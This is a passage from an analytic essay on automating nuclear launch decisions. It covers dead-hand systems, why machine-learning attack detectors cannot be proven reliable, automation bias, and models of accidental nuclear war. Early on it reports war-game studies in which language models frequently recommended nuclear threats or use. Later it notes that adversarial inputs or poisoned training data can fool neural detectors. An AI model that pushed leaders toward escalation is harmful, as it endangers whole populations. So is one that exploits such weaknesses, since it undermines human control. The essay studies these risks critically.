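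Neither study tested a launch system, so they are better evidence of how models might advise people. Even then, a military would give its model different instructions and documents, and staff could reject its advice. Neither study had people complete the same task, so we do not know whether human players would have been more restrained under Payne's scoring. Newer models have since replaced the ones he tested and may behave differently.

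### How the debate confuses them

Perimeter used fixed rules and probably left the final decision to people, so it does not prove that states will entrust nuclear launch to AI, although people often cite it as proof.

Su and colleagues use the 1983 Soviet false alarm to illustrate the danger of immature AI in early warning. The comparison holds for the officers, who must be willing to doubt any warning system. It is less useful for predicting how the software would fail, because a classifier would misread different events, for reasons that are harder to trace.

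Chatbot errors are equally poor evidence about dead-hand systems. A dead hand made of blast detectors and timers has no opponent to bluff and cannot be persuaded to escalate. It gives the same output whenever it receives the same readings. It has its own faults, but war games between language models would not reveal them. Claude never recommended nuclear use in Jensen and colleagues' tests, but that result is also irrelevant to a dead hand's safety.

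Retellings have also distorted Payne's results. AI Frontiers writes that the models "reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time". The figure is a share of games, though the wording suggests a share of decisions. *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (King's College London, 2026) describes the 95% as threats. In Payne's paper, both sides engaged in nuclear signalling in 95% of games, and tactical nuclear use also occurred in 95% of games. *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026), a commentary on the alarming headlines, gives separate figures for signalling and use.

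The forum post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* takes its title from Payne's games, which produced two accidental wars and one deliberate war. The post calls the title accurate but says it should make readers look more closely at how Payne designed the accidents. He gave each nuclear-level action a 5% to 15% chance of an accident that would make it one to three steps more extreme. The number of accidental wars therefore depended partly on a rate he chose, and it does not show how often real launch systems fail.

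### Influence through advice

A better argument for connecting language models with nuclear risk is that they may influence leaders long before anyone lets them launch anything. An analyst might use a model to summarise intercepted messages, a planner to draft options, and an adviser to shorten the result for the leader. People would make every decision, but the models would affect which facts and options the leader saw. Jensen and colleagues worry that tools which recommend nuclear threats this readily could make such threats seem more normal.

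A model can influence a leader who would never knowingly defer to one, because he may not know that it helped write his briefing. AI Frontiers argues that leaders would not follow a machine's advice against their own judgement, and notes that only 3% of Americans think people should trust information from AI even "almost all of the time". But it also warns that invented facts and biased software could lead people to miscalculate, and that AI-generated fakes have already misled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers.

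Advice from a language model could also matter in a state whose dead hand relies on sensors and fixed rules. If the model exaggerated the danger of an attack, the leader might switch the system on, and the sensors and rules would then control the launch. The model's advice would have helped cause any mistaken launch that followed, even though the model did not control the system. Nobody has reported such a case.

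Weaker nuclear powers would not need to develop their own models, because several of those that Jensen and colleagues tested are free to download. These include GLM and DeepSeek, which recommended nuclear options most often, and ERNIE, which did so least often. The tests used only English, so the rates might differ in Korean or Urdu. Jensen and colleagues cite a study in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

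### Which dangers require new technology

| Danger | Software required | Could a weak state create it? |
|---|---|---|
| A dead hand mistakes an explosion and a broken link for a decapitation strike | Fixed rules | Yes, with sensors of the kind Perimeter used |
| A radar fault sets off an automated launch on warning | Fixed rules | Yes, though good radars and satellites are harder to obtain than the software |
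| A trained detector mistakes an unfamiliar event for an attack | Machine learning | Probably, using simulated training data |
| A rival finds hidden launchers quickly enough to destroy them | Machine learning and many sensors | Mostly a danger to weak states, not one they create |
| Unreliable advice pushes a leader to escalate | A language model, not necessarily the newest | Yes, with a downloaded model |
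| A machine assesses an attack and chooses the response | Probably a frontier model, if it is to work at all well | Yes, but probably only a poor version |

Only the last of these dangers clearly depends on frontier AI, and it resembles what Lowther and McGiffin proposed for the United States. A weak state that only wanted to ensure retaliation after its leader's death could use fixed rules, which are cheaper and easier to inspect. A promise to keep a human in control of every launch would prohibit this, but a promise to keep AI out of launch decisions, read narrowly, would not.

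## Why a machine-learning attack detector cannot be proven reliable

A state that lets software trigger or speed up a launch needs to know how often that software will falsely report an attack. Engineers cannot establish this for a machine-learning detector before it goes into service, even if they have built an excellent one.

### Training on attacks that never happened

Engineers would have plenty of harmless readings to train a detector on, because satellites and radars record fires, aircraft and weather every day. But no state has ever fired nuclear missiles at another, so engineers would have to simulate the readings from an attack.

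Developers could add recordings of space launches, missile tests and exercises to the detector's training data. These show what a rocket looks like in flight, but a test missile usually flies alone and from a known site. An attack might involve hundreds of missiles, with decoys and jamming. Simulations would have to supply everything the tests leave out, including what the enemy would do to the sensors.

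Engineers would then test the detector on examples they had kept out of its training. This standard check exposes software that has memorised its training examples, but here the test attacks would come from the same simulator as the training attacks. If the simulator's designers wrongly assumed that every attack starts with a large salvo, the detector could get a perfect score and still miss a real attack that started with one missile.

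Arms control researchers face a similar shortage of data. *Machine learning inference of fission yields from gamma spectroscopy* (2026) proposes software to estimate the size of very small nuclear tests. The software would be trained mainly on physics simulations because little real data from such tests is expected. Estimating a test's size is easier than detecting an attack, because gamma rays obey known laws, whereas an attack also depends on the choices of an enemy who wants surprise.

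People also make mistakes when they label real recordings. In a field experiment on medical images, *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that labellers missed more target cases when these made up 20% of the images used to give them feedback than when they made up half. Models trained on the labels showed a similar pattern. People who label warning data would seldom see a missile launch, so they might miss some launches in the same way.

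Predicting an attack before any missile is launched would be harder still. Horowitz and colleagues write that there is "zero actual data" on what reliably indicates a coming first strike. A state preparing to strike first may look much like one that fears an attack and is preparing to retaliate. Horowitz and colleagues think machine learning could at best detect that something was unusual.

A KGB computer program called VRYAN tracked the balance of power and was supposed to show Soviet leaders when they would have to strike first. Intelligence officers tended to submit information that fitted their leaders' fears about the United States, so the program's assessments reinforced those fears. A machine-learning system trained on such reports would have the same weakness.

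### Why nearly every alarm would be false

Suppose a detector scans for missiles once a minute, gives one false alarm per million scans, and never misses a real attack. Suppose also that the chance of a real attack is 0.1% a year. A year has about 526,000 minutes, so over 1,000 years the detector would give, on average, about 526 false alarms and one true one, and only about one alarm in 500 would be real.

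The detector would have to give far fewer false alarms. Better detection of real attacks would not help, because the example already assumes that it detects every one.

| False alarms per scan | False alarms per year | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 5.3 | About 1 in 5,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.53 | About 1 in 500 |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.005 | About 1 in 6 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.0005 | About 2 in 3 |

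A detector's score can also mislead. Suppose engineers train a detector on equal numbers of attacks and harmless events, and it gives one scan a score of 0.93 for an attack. Even if the score is accurate for the training data, it means a 93% chance of an attack only where half of all scans show one. If an attack occurs once in 1,000 years of scans, the same evidence means the chance is about 1 in 40 million.

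The probability that an alarm is real also depends on the political situation. If the detector has about a 1% chance of giving a false alarm in a given week, and the chance of an attack that week is also 1%, an alarm is about as likely to be real as false. A heat sensor cannot measure how close two governments are to war. A crisis makes an attack more likely, but it also brings exercises and extra flights, which could raise the false-alarm rate.

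These figures treat every scan as a separate chance of error. In practice, a strange reflection or a faulty part would probably cause errors in many scans in a row. There would then be fewer false alarms, but each would last longer and look more convincing.

### How long a test would have to run

Suppose a state wants fewer than one false alarm in 1,000 years before it lets the detector act alone. If the detector gives false alarms at a constant yearly rate *r*, its chance of giving none in *T* years is

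e^(−*rT*)

A detector that averages three false alarms every *T* years has about a 5% chance of producing none in that time. After *T* years without a false alarm, engineers can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3/*T* per year. To show that it is below one in 1,000 years, they would need about 3,000 years of operation in realistic conditions without a false alarm. After 20 years without one, they still could not rule out a rate of one every seven years.

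*Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) describes zero-failure testing as a well-established technique. It works for modest reliability claims, but testing time grows in proportion to the reliability engineers want to show.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) applied this kind of reasoning to systems such as aircraft controls. If a system meets a requirement of no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight, one copy under test would run for more than a million years, on average, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce the first failure.

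Fixing faults as they appear helps less over time, because the common faults show up first and the rare ones remain. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. They also show that if a program has run for some time without failure, someone who knows nothing else about it should give it only a 50% chance of running that long again without failure.

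Simulation could compress three thousand years of scans, about 1.6 billion, into under three weeks if a hundred computers each handled ten a second. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible, but warn that confidence then depends on other things, such as whether the test set-up is trustworthy. A billion simulated scans could show that an attack detector rarely fails in the situations its designers imagined, but would provide little evidence about how it performs in others.

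The two 1993 papers are about ordinary software, so the same limits apply to rule-based warning systems. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that even IEC 61508, a safety standard that recommends statistical testing for its most critical software, acknowledges how hard it is to demonstrate extreme reliability this way.

Engineers can check ordinary software against a list of what it should do. *SoK* (2026), a paper on certifying product security, argues that nobody yet knows what such a list should contain for a machine-learning classifier, because people discover its typical failures instead of specifying them in advance. Retraining also changes the detector, so a long record without false alarms comes partly from earlier versions.

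### The 1983 alarm and unfamiliar events

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system falsely reported five American missiles, and its computer gave the report the highest level of confidence. The usual explanation is that a satellite had picked up sunlight reflected off high clouds.

That system followed fixed rules, but a trained detector could make the same mistake. If its training data included no such reflections, it would have to classify one by its similarity to the events it was trained on, and bright points near a missile field look like launches. Specialists call a difference between the training data and the conditions of use "distribution shift". Engineers could add the reflection to the training data afterwards, but this would protect the detector only against similar reflections.

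Stanislav Petrov, the officer who reported a malfunction instead of an attack, used knowledge that was not in the satellite data. He thought the United States was unlikely to start a nuclear war with five missiles. Designers could turn this reasoning into a rule for the detector to ignore very small attacks, but an enemy who learned of the rule could exploit it.

Petrov also said he had "a funny feeling" in his gut and thought the chance of a real attack was about even. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that the screen should have displayed "flash", which the satellite measured, instead of "launch", which was an interpretation. The officer would have needed an extra step to interpret the signal, but the machine would not have presented a guess as a fact.

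### Deceiving the sensors

The testing calculation assumes that errors happen by chance, but an enemy would try to cause them. Armies have long used decoys and jamming, and machine learning gives them new targets. Carefully designed false data can lead a neural network, the kind of software behind most recent AI progress, to a wrong answer with high confidence. Horowitz and colleagues wrote in 2019 that training on examples of such data reduced the problem but that no solution was known. An enemy could also tamper with the training data so that the detector learned to make errors.

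A detector that makes one mistake per million ordinary scans might still fail every time on an input designed to fool it. The most obvious use of such an input is to hide a real attack. Provoking a false alarm in a nuclear state would be reckless, but Horowitz notes that third parties might also interfere with warning software, and one of them might want its enemies to fight each other. A rival could also cause false alarms in peacetime until officers stopped trusting the detector.

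### Officers who trust the detector too much or too little

An officer who checks the detector's output protects against its errors only if he is prepared to overrule it. In experiments by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, some participants in a simulated flight task used a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. They did worse than participants without it. They missed events that the aid did not report, and followed its wrong advice even when their training and fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

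Automation bias has also killed people. At the start of the Iraq war in 2003, American crews operating Patriot air-defence missiles shot down two friendly aircraft. The crews made the final decision to fire, but they believed incorrect signals from their automated radar. Army investigators found that Patriot units had a culture of "trusting the system without question".

Neither case closely matches nuclear warning. The participants in the experiments faced no real danger, and the Patriot crews had to decide whether to shoot down an aircraft, not whether to report a nuclear attack. Petrov's scepticism shows that the bias is not inevitable, and Patriot operators now train to resist it. But a government cannot assume that an additional officer will catch most of the detector's mistakes.

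Horowitz describes three phases of people's trust in a new technology. In the automation bias period, they overrate it. In the trust gap, the technology has improved but they trust it too little. In calibration, experience brings their trust into line with its performance. His example of a trust gap is the Union generals in the American Civil War who kept muzzle-loading rifles although better designs were ready.

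Horowitz considers the first stage the most dangerous for nuclear stability, because armed forces may rely on software that is not ready. Too little trust is also risky, because officers might ignore a good detector that could have exposed a false alarm. He adds that slightly too little trust could be useful in missile warning, as a hedge against automation bias.

Officers get very little of the experience they need to learn how much to trust an attack detector. If it raised one false alarm every two years, an officer posted for three years would see one or two, and would probably never see it identify a real attack. A detector that stays silent could be excellent or unable to detect an attack at all. Officers might trust it too much for years and then too little after one embarrassing false alarm. Exercises with planted errors could help, though officers may behave differently when they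 suspect a drill.

### Fewer sensors and fewer checks

The best check on a false alarm is a second sensor that works differently, which a state with only a radar network lacks. Suppose a satellite system and a radar network each give one false alarm every two years, and each alarm lasts ten minutes. If their errors are independent, their false alarms will overlap only about once in 100,000 years.

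This protection shrinks quickly if the errors have common causes. If 1% of the satellite system's false alarms come from something that also causes false alarms on the radar, such as an error in shared software, both systems will give false alarms together about once in 200 years. A century of operation would probably pass without this happening, so engineers could easily conclude, wrongly, that the sensors were independent.

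Separately written programs that check one another can still fail together. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which researchers ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for every version. Satellites that detect heat and radars that detect reflected radio waves differ much more than two programs do, so a second kind of sensor is a better safeguard than a second classifier that uses the same radar data.

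A weaker nuclear power is likely to have fewer kinds of sensor. North Korea, for example, relies on ground radar. An enemy would have fewer sensors to deceive, and the weaker power's engineers would have fewer recordings of foreign launches to train the detector on. If its radar detected missiles only late in flight, its officers would also have less time to wait for confirmation.

Such a state might make its detector more sensitive for fear of missing an attack. If it accepted one false alarm per 100,000 scans instead of one per million, it would get about five false alarms a year. The states most tempted to automate would therefore tend to have the least reliable warnings and the fewest ways to check them.

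### What testing can still show

Engineers can test parts of the detector's job on real events. Space launches and missile tests show whether it recognises a rocket and predicts its path, and ordinary recordings show how often it mistakes fires or aircraft for launches. Littlewood and Strigini explain that engineers can estimate a whole system's reliability from that of its parts only if they have correctly described how the parts work together. An attack detector combines its parts to judge whether several launches amount to an attack, and there is no real data on that judgement.

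Machine learning could also improve on existing warning systems. *Out of the Loop Again* argues that it might reduce both false alarms and missed attacks. Horowitz adds that detecting a launch sooner could give leaders more time to think, which would reduce the pressure to act on a false alarm.

Engineers could test the claim about false alarms by running a new detector alongside an old one. Suppose the old system gives one false alarm every two years and the new one gives none in ten years. The engineers could then be 95% confident that the new detector's rate is below 0.3 a year, compared with 0.5 for the old one. If the new detector also recognised real launches at least as well, this would be a good reason to let it advise officers. But ten years without a false alarm is far too short a record to show a rate below one in 1,000 years.

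Human judgement has not passed such a test either. Petrov's decision is a single case, and another officer might have reported an attack. Tired or frightened people make mistakes that a machine would not. There has been no mistaken nuclear launch in the roughly 65 years since the first missile-warning radars, but by the 3/*T* rule this shows only that the yearly rate of such launches is probably below about 5%.

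This is a good reply to the assumption that only machines are unsafe, but it does not justify removing people, because officers and detectors tend to fail for different reasons. An officer can telephone another radar station or consider whether an attack makes political sense. Without the officer, the state would depend entirely on a detector whose false-alarm rate it could not establish.

The case against letting a trained detector start a launch on its own therefore holds even if the detector is better than most officers, because its owner could not know whether it was good enough. Horowitz says that doubts about validating AI in critical systems are already a key obstacle to the American military adopting it. A weaker nuclear power would have the same doubts, but it might automate launch anyway if it thought that waiting for proof would leave it unable to retaliate.

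## How automation changes the probability of accidental nuclear war

A false alarm starts a nuclear war only if nobody catches the mistake in time and a launch follows. Analysts therefore usually estimate the yearly risk by multiplying three terms:

yearly risk = serious false alarms per year × chance that each survives review × chance that a launch follows

If there is one serious false alarm a year, with a 3% chance that it survives review and a one-in-three chance that leaders then launch, the risk of an accidental launch is about 1% a year. The false alarm rate is close to the American record around 1980, but the two probabilities are little better than guesses.

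### The American warning conferences and the alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1995

NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, handles a possible attack in stages. Duty officers first hold a missile display conference to decide whether a signal is real. If the signal still looks like a threat, NORAD's commander calls a threat assessment conference. The president joins at the next stage, the missile attack conference.

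*The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985) gives NORAD's counts for 1977 to 1983. Display conferences about possible threats rose from 43 a year to 255. There were two threat assessment conferences a year in 1978, 1979 and 1980, and none in the other four years. Marsh attributes the rise in display conferences to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new criteria for calling a conference, so the rise does not show that the danger was growing.

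In 1979 a training tape that simulated a large Soviet attack ran on NORAD's live warning computers. In 1980 a faulty computer chip produced another report of incoming missiles. Both times, officers checked with the sensor sites, whose displays showed no sign of a launch. No American alarm is known to have reached a missile attack conference.

The false alarm that may have escalated furthest occurred on 25 January 1995, when a Russian radar detected a scientific rocket launched from off the coast of Norway. The rocket apparently looked like a missile from an American submarine. Even a single missile could have worried Russia, because a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere might have disabled its warning systems before a larger attack. Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel (1997) used the incident in *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert* as the basis for a minute-by-minute account of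 how a war could begin. But Barrett, in *False Alarms, True Dangers?* (2016), cautions that the evidence does not clearly show that Russia's top leaders mistook the rocket for a missile.

### Estimates of the risk with people in charge

In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) studied how little time a crisis would leave to respond. They concluded that if the superpowers adopted launch on warning, a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of lengthy crises.

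A short calculation shows why time matters so much. If officers need *y* minutes on average to explain a false alarm, and leaders must decide within *w* minutes, one common assumption is that the chance of the alarm still being unexplained at the deadline is

e^(−*w*/*y*)

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) uses this formula with a central value of 3.5 minutes for *y*. It assumes that under launch on warning, American leaders have about 20 minutes to decide how to respond to missiles that seem to come from Russian territory, which leaves only 0.3% of false alarms unexplained. If the missiles seem to come from a submarine near the coast, leaders have about three minutes, which leaves 40% unexplained.

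NORAD averaged 143 display conferences a year to evaluate possible missile warnings, so a thirty-day crisis would include about 12 at that rate. The chance that at least one warning would remain unexplained at the deadline is under 4% if staff have 20 minutes to evaluate each one, and about 99% if they have three minutes. Missile flight times between neighbours such as India and Pakistan are closer to those of submarine-launched missiles.

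Marsh objected to an earlier version of Crissey and Sennott's work because it counted every display conference as a false alarm. She counted only the six threat assessment conferences, or about one a year. She reasoned that an accidental war could come after about a year if a president launched on a warning from one kind of sensor. If he waited for both satellites and radars to report an attack, two false alarms would have to overlap for at least three minutes, which would happen about once in 19,000 years.

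That second figure assumes that false alarms on the two systems are independent. The chip that failed in 1980 was in neither the satellites nor the radars, and Barrett points out that a second sensor does not protect against this kind of fault. The officers did not rely on the computer's display because they could check directly with the sensor sites.

Barrett and colleagues built the most complete published model. They calculated the yearly chance that the United States or Russia would launch because it wrongly believed the other had attacked, and repeated the calculation 10,000 times with each uncertain input drawn at random from a range.

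| | Mean | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders might launch in calm periods or crises | 2% | 0.9% | 0.02% to 7% |
| Leaders would launch only in a crisis | 1% | 0.3% | 0.001% to 5% |

Crises account for about half the average risk in the first row, although under the model's assumptions the two countries are in crisis less than 0.2% of the time. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) explain in *Appendix and Supplement* that NORAD would lower its standard of evidence in a crisis. A report from one kind of sensor would be enough for high confidence, and officers would treat the unexplained loss of a sensor as a sign of attack.

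Lundgren (2013), in *What Are the Odds?*, put the expected probability of a nuclear war over the previous 66 years, including both deliberate escalation and accidents, above 50%, or about 1% a year at a constant rate. The engineer Martin Hellman also estimated about 1% a year from all causes. This agreement only weakly supports the figure, because there are few past crises to learn from and Barrett and colleagues took their crisis rate partly from Hellman.

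In *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) described 14 ways a nuclear war could start and listed 60 historical incidents, but gave no probability because they thought it would require too much guesswork. Some experts argue that many of those incidents came quite close to war, while others argue that none has come close since 1945.

### What each posture changes

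All of these estimates assume that people decide whether to launch. The table uses invented numbers to compare the yearly risk under that arrangement with the risk under the two automated ones.

| | Human launch on warning | Automated launch on warning | Dead-hand system |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can set it off by mistake | A false warning of missiles | A false warning of missiles | A false sign of a nuclear attack, with contact lost |
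| Checks before launch | Other sensors and officers | Only the checks that engineers built in | Several kinds of sensor, and perhaps a crew |
| Who can refuse | The leader | Nobody | The crew, if there is one |
| Yearly risk in the examples | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | Between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 10,000 |

Automating launch on warning removes the leader's chance to refuse, so the last term of the formula becomes 1. In the opening example, this would raise the risk from 1 in 100 to 1 in 33 if officers still reviewed each alarm. If a machine reviewed the alarms instead, it might stop fewer of them. If it checked each alarm against a second sensor and caught 90% of the false ones, it would start a war about once every ten years. If it launched on any serious alarm from one warning system, it would start a war about once a year.

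During the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, an automated system that read only NORAD's central computers could have launched both times. A system that also took readings directly from the radar and satellite sites would probably not have launched, because the sites had detected nothing. Engineers can therefore automate some of the checking that the officers did, but they have to foresee that the central computer might be wrong.

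The less often leaders would launch in response to a false alarm, the more removing them from the decision raises the risk of accidental nuclear war. Removing them triples the risk if they would launch one time in three, and multiplies it by a hundred if they would launch one time in a hundred. People who trust leaders to recognise a false alarm therefore have the most reason to worry about automation.

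Some critics of launch on warning doubt that a leader's judgment adds much. Wallace said that with less than a minute to decide, a human "performs no better than a computer", because he would only follow standard procedures. Arms Control Wonk's *Blair on Hair Trigger Alert* (2007) quotes Blair as calling much of the American and Russian decision process "quasi-automatic" and comparing it to "going to war by checklist". If they are right, automating the last step adds less danger than it seems to, but only because leaving that step to humans is already so dangerous. Their argument is strongest for very short flight times, since with 20 minutes officers can still telephone a radar station.

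A state could limit the danger by switching its automated system on only in a crisis. This would greatly reduce the time in which a fault could start a war, but the system would then be on when exercises, jamming and sensor failures were most likely.

### A dead hand with independent and shared causes

A dead-hand system waits for explosions, so a false warning of missiles should not set it off. Phillips claims in *No Launch on Warning* that giving up launch on warning would eliminate the risk of a false warning starting a war. A state that relied only on a dead hand would gain most of this benefit but take on a different risk.

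In Barrett's model, Perimeter could cause a mistaken launch only if it was on, its sensors registered an apparent nuclear explosion, contact with the leadership failed at about the same time, and the crew let the launch proceed. He gives no probabilities for these steps, so the following numbers are invented.

Suppose there is a 0.1 chance that a state switches its dead hand on in a given year, a 0.001 chance that the system then wrongly detects explosions, and a 0.01 chance that contact with the leaders is lost at the same time. No crew can stop the launch. If these events are independent, the yearly risk is

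0.1 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.000001

or one in a million. If whatever causes the false reading also cuts contact, the last term becomes 1:

0.1 × 0.001 × 1 = 0.0001

If every false reading also cuts contact, the risk is one in ten thousand, a hundred times higher than if the two failures were independent, even though neither the sensors nor the telephone lines have become less reliable. If only a tenth of false readings cut contact, the risk is still about eleven times the independent figure.

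A conventional strike could easily cause both, as in the earlier example of a South Korean raid that cuts a nuclear communications link. Barrett notes that standard American air doctrine calls for attacks on an enemy's command posts and air defences, so such strikes would be likely in a conventional war. Conventional bombs should not trigger a dead hand that must also detect radiation before launching, unless they hit a reactor or a warhead store and scatter radioactive material.

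Natural disasters can also produce these signals together. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami in Japan cut power and telephone lines, and the damaged Fukushima nuclear plant suffered explosions and released radioactive material. Japan has no nuclear weapons, and a system that required all the signals within minutes would probably not have reacted, because these events took place over several days. A system that allowed more time, to avoid missing an attack, might have reacted.

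Meteoroids are a less likely cause, but the data on them are better. According to Barrett, about eight a year explode somewhere on Earth with the energy of at least a kiloton of TNT. American satellites detected one over the Pacific in October 1990, and the Defense Department took months to establish that it was not a nuclear explosion. If meteoroids fall at random, one this large would explode within 100 kilometres of a particular capital about once in 2,000 years. Many explode too high to shake the ground or break a cable, and the dead hand would also have to be on at the time.

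The explosion could also be nuclear but come from somebody else. Barrett imagines terrorists setting off a bomb near Moscow, which would trigger the sensors and cut the links to headquarters at the same time. He considers an attack by a third country, such as China, particularly dangerous because it would probably combine explosions with attacks on communications. Better sensors would not help in either case, since they would correctly detect a nuclear explosion but not show who caused it.

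A crew with no outside information, such as a foreign radio broadcast, might still refuse to launch. If it refused half the time, it would halve the risk in the example, but making the causes independent would reduce the risk much more.

The invented figures also depend on the system being on only occasionally. If it stays on for a month each time, it is on for an average of three days a year. Leaving it on permanently would raise the shared-cause risk to about 1 in 80 a year, slightly more than for human launch on warning. This calculation probably overstates the increase, since false signals should be rarer in calm periods, but it shows that the safety of a dead hand depends on the rules for switching it off.

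### Whether a dead hand can lower the total risk

The designers of Perimeter argued that leaders who are sure their own side will retaliate can wait out a doubtful alarm. Barrett reports that some Western analysts have also thought a dead hand could be less dangerous than launch on warning.

We can test this argument with the numbers above. Suppose launch on warning creates a 1% yearly risk, half of it in crises, when leaders would switch the dead hand on. The dead hand can reduce only the 0.5% risk from crises, and in the shared-cause case it adds a 0.01% risk itself. It therefore lowers the total risk if it cuts the chance that leaders launch on a false alarm in a crisis by more than 2%. If the causes are independent, a smaller cut would be enough.

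The argument therefore holds in theory, but a state with a dead hand may still keep launch on warning. The Soviet Union had both, as Blair (2014) also notes, although its leaders might have been even quicker to launch without Perimeter.

A leader who feels safer might also take more risks. If having a dead hand made crises 10% more frequent, the extra risk from launch on warning would be 0.05% a year, five times the risk that the dead hand adds directly. To lower the total risk, the dead hand would then have to make leaders about 11% less likely to launch on a false alarm.

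The benefit also depends on the state already having a dangerous launch-on-warning policy. North Korea's warning sensors are so poor that it may have little ability to launch on warning. A dead hand would then remove little of the existing risk and add its own. It might still make Kim less likely to strike first after misreading an exercise as an attack, but giving a deputy authority to retaliate might do the same. The safety argument is therefore better for a state like Russia than for the weaker powers with the strongest incentive to automate.

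### When two rivals' alerts feed each other

The calculations so far have treated each state's false alarms separately, but a rival can observe how a state responds to a false alarm. If missile launchers leave their garages after a radar fault, the rival may raise its own alert, and the first state may take that as confirmation of the original alarm.

Marsh describes an early model of this problem by Bernard Bereanu, who treated the American and Soviet warning and launch systems as four connected machines. A false alarm in one would set off the next until both countries had launched. Marsh objected that people stood between these systems and could stop the sequence. This was a good objection for the forces of 1985, but it would not apply to two rivals that had both automated launch on warning.

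People can stop an escalation at any step. If each side has a 50% chance of responding to the other's latest move with a further one, the chance of ten responses in a row is about 0.1%. If automation raises the chance of each response to 90%, the chance of ten in a row rises to about 35%. Automated responses would also come faster, leaving less time for the two governments to talk by telephone.

Even without such a sequence, a rival's alert makes a false alarm more convincing. Barrett and colleagues cite Blair's account that NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and intelligence about the enemy's intentions, and needed warnings from any two of the three to have high confidence in an attack. Once intelligence officers reported that the rival was preparing for war, a false alarm from either satellites or radars would have been enough to reach that level. If such false alarms happen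 once a year on average, the chance of at least one during a month-long crisis is about 8%.

A rival's actions can also help trigger a dead hand. A state that fears its enemy has switched one on might jam or hack the enemy's communications, and could cut the link whose loss the system treats as evidence of an attack. If one side launches by mistake, the other side's dead hand will detect real explosions and may retaliate as designed, whereas surviving leaders might have recognised the mistake and stopped at one exchange.

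### Measured and guessed inputs

| Input | Basis for the figure |
|---|---|
| American false alarms | NORAD's counts for 1977 to 1983; it has released none since the mid-1980s |
| Soviet and Russian false alarms | Assumed to match the American rate |
| Yearly chance of a US–Russian crisis | Between 0 and 6%, from counting one to three crises in 50 years |
| Chance that leaders launch on a false alarm in calm periods | One case, the Norwegian rocket |
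| Chance that leaders launch on a false alarm in a crisis | Anything from 0 to 100%, because there are no cases |
| Chance that a dead hand wrongly detects explosions | Measured rates for meteoroids, but no public data on the sensors |
| Chance that a dead hand loses contact with the leaders | No public data |

The inputs that matter most for estimating the effect of automation are the least certain. Nobody knows how often leaders would launch on a convincing false alarm, so nobody can say how much safety would be lost by replacing them with a machine. The rate at which a dead hand would lose communications without an attack is also unknown. American controllers lost contact with 50 nuclear missiles for 45 minutes in October 2010, but one incident is not enough to estimate that rate for another country's system.

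With so little data, the estimates can also change in counterintuitive ways. Barrett and colleagues count the Norwegian rocket as one occasion on which a leader considered launching and held back, which puts the average chance of launch at one in three. Removing this doubtful case would leave them with no evidence of restraint and raise the average to one in two. Similarly, when they assumed fewer false alarms, the estimated risk fell proportionally less than the number of alarms, because there were then fewer recorded cases of officers identifying alarms as false.

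Comparisons within a model are more reliable than its totals. Barrett and colleagues found that ordinary false alarms produced at least ten times as many serious mistaken warnings as nuclear terrorism did. They also found that keeping both sides' missile submarines far from each other's coasts would cut the median annual risk from 0.9% to 0.3%, because leaders would have more time to decide. Errors in the false-alarm rate affect both percentages, so the comparison can be useful even if neither is accurate.

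Hellman writes in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that detailed risk models can reveal routes to nuclear use that people might otherwise miss. Hellman now prefers a simpler method for a first estimate of the total risk, but still recommends detailed models for finding ways to reduce it. For a dead hand, such models are useful for finding single events that could satisfy several of its launch conditions at once. Engineers can look for these events without knowing how likely any of them is.

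There is no comparable public count of false alarms for Pakistan or North Korea. Writing for Rethink Priorities, Oliver Guest guessed that, across all countries, AI short of a transformative breakthrough raises the chance of nuclear war over 30 years by about 30%. He attributed roughly 30% of that increase to delegated launch authority, so delegation would raise the risk by about a tenth of its existing level. He says the numbers are subjective and do not come from a formal model.

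## Whether small arsenals are easier or harder to automate safely

Most of the states with a strong incentive to automate have small arsenals, and scholars have argued since the 1980s about whether such states can control nuclear weapons safely. Waltz (1981), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that new nuclear states would be careful because the consequences of a mistake are so obvious. Scott Sagan replied, in his chapter of a later book of the same title in which the two men debated, that military organisations run the weapons, follow rigid routines and protect their own interests. The points about automation that follow are inferred from these arguments, since neither man was writing about machines that launch missiles.

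### Waltz's case for careful states

Waltz set three requirements for a nuclear force that deters. Part of the force must appear able to survive an attack and strike back. Its survival must not depend on firing early at what may be a false alarm. The weapons must not be prone to accidental or unauthorised use. *Recasting the Proliferation Optimism-Pessimism Debate* (Knopf 2002) finds that proliferation optimists and pessimists accept broadly the same requirements. Both should therefore reject automated launch on warning, which fails the second requirement by design. A dead hand could meet the second requirement, because it waits for explosions, but it might fail the third.

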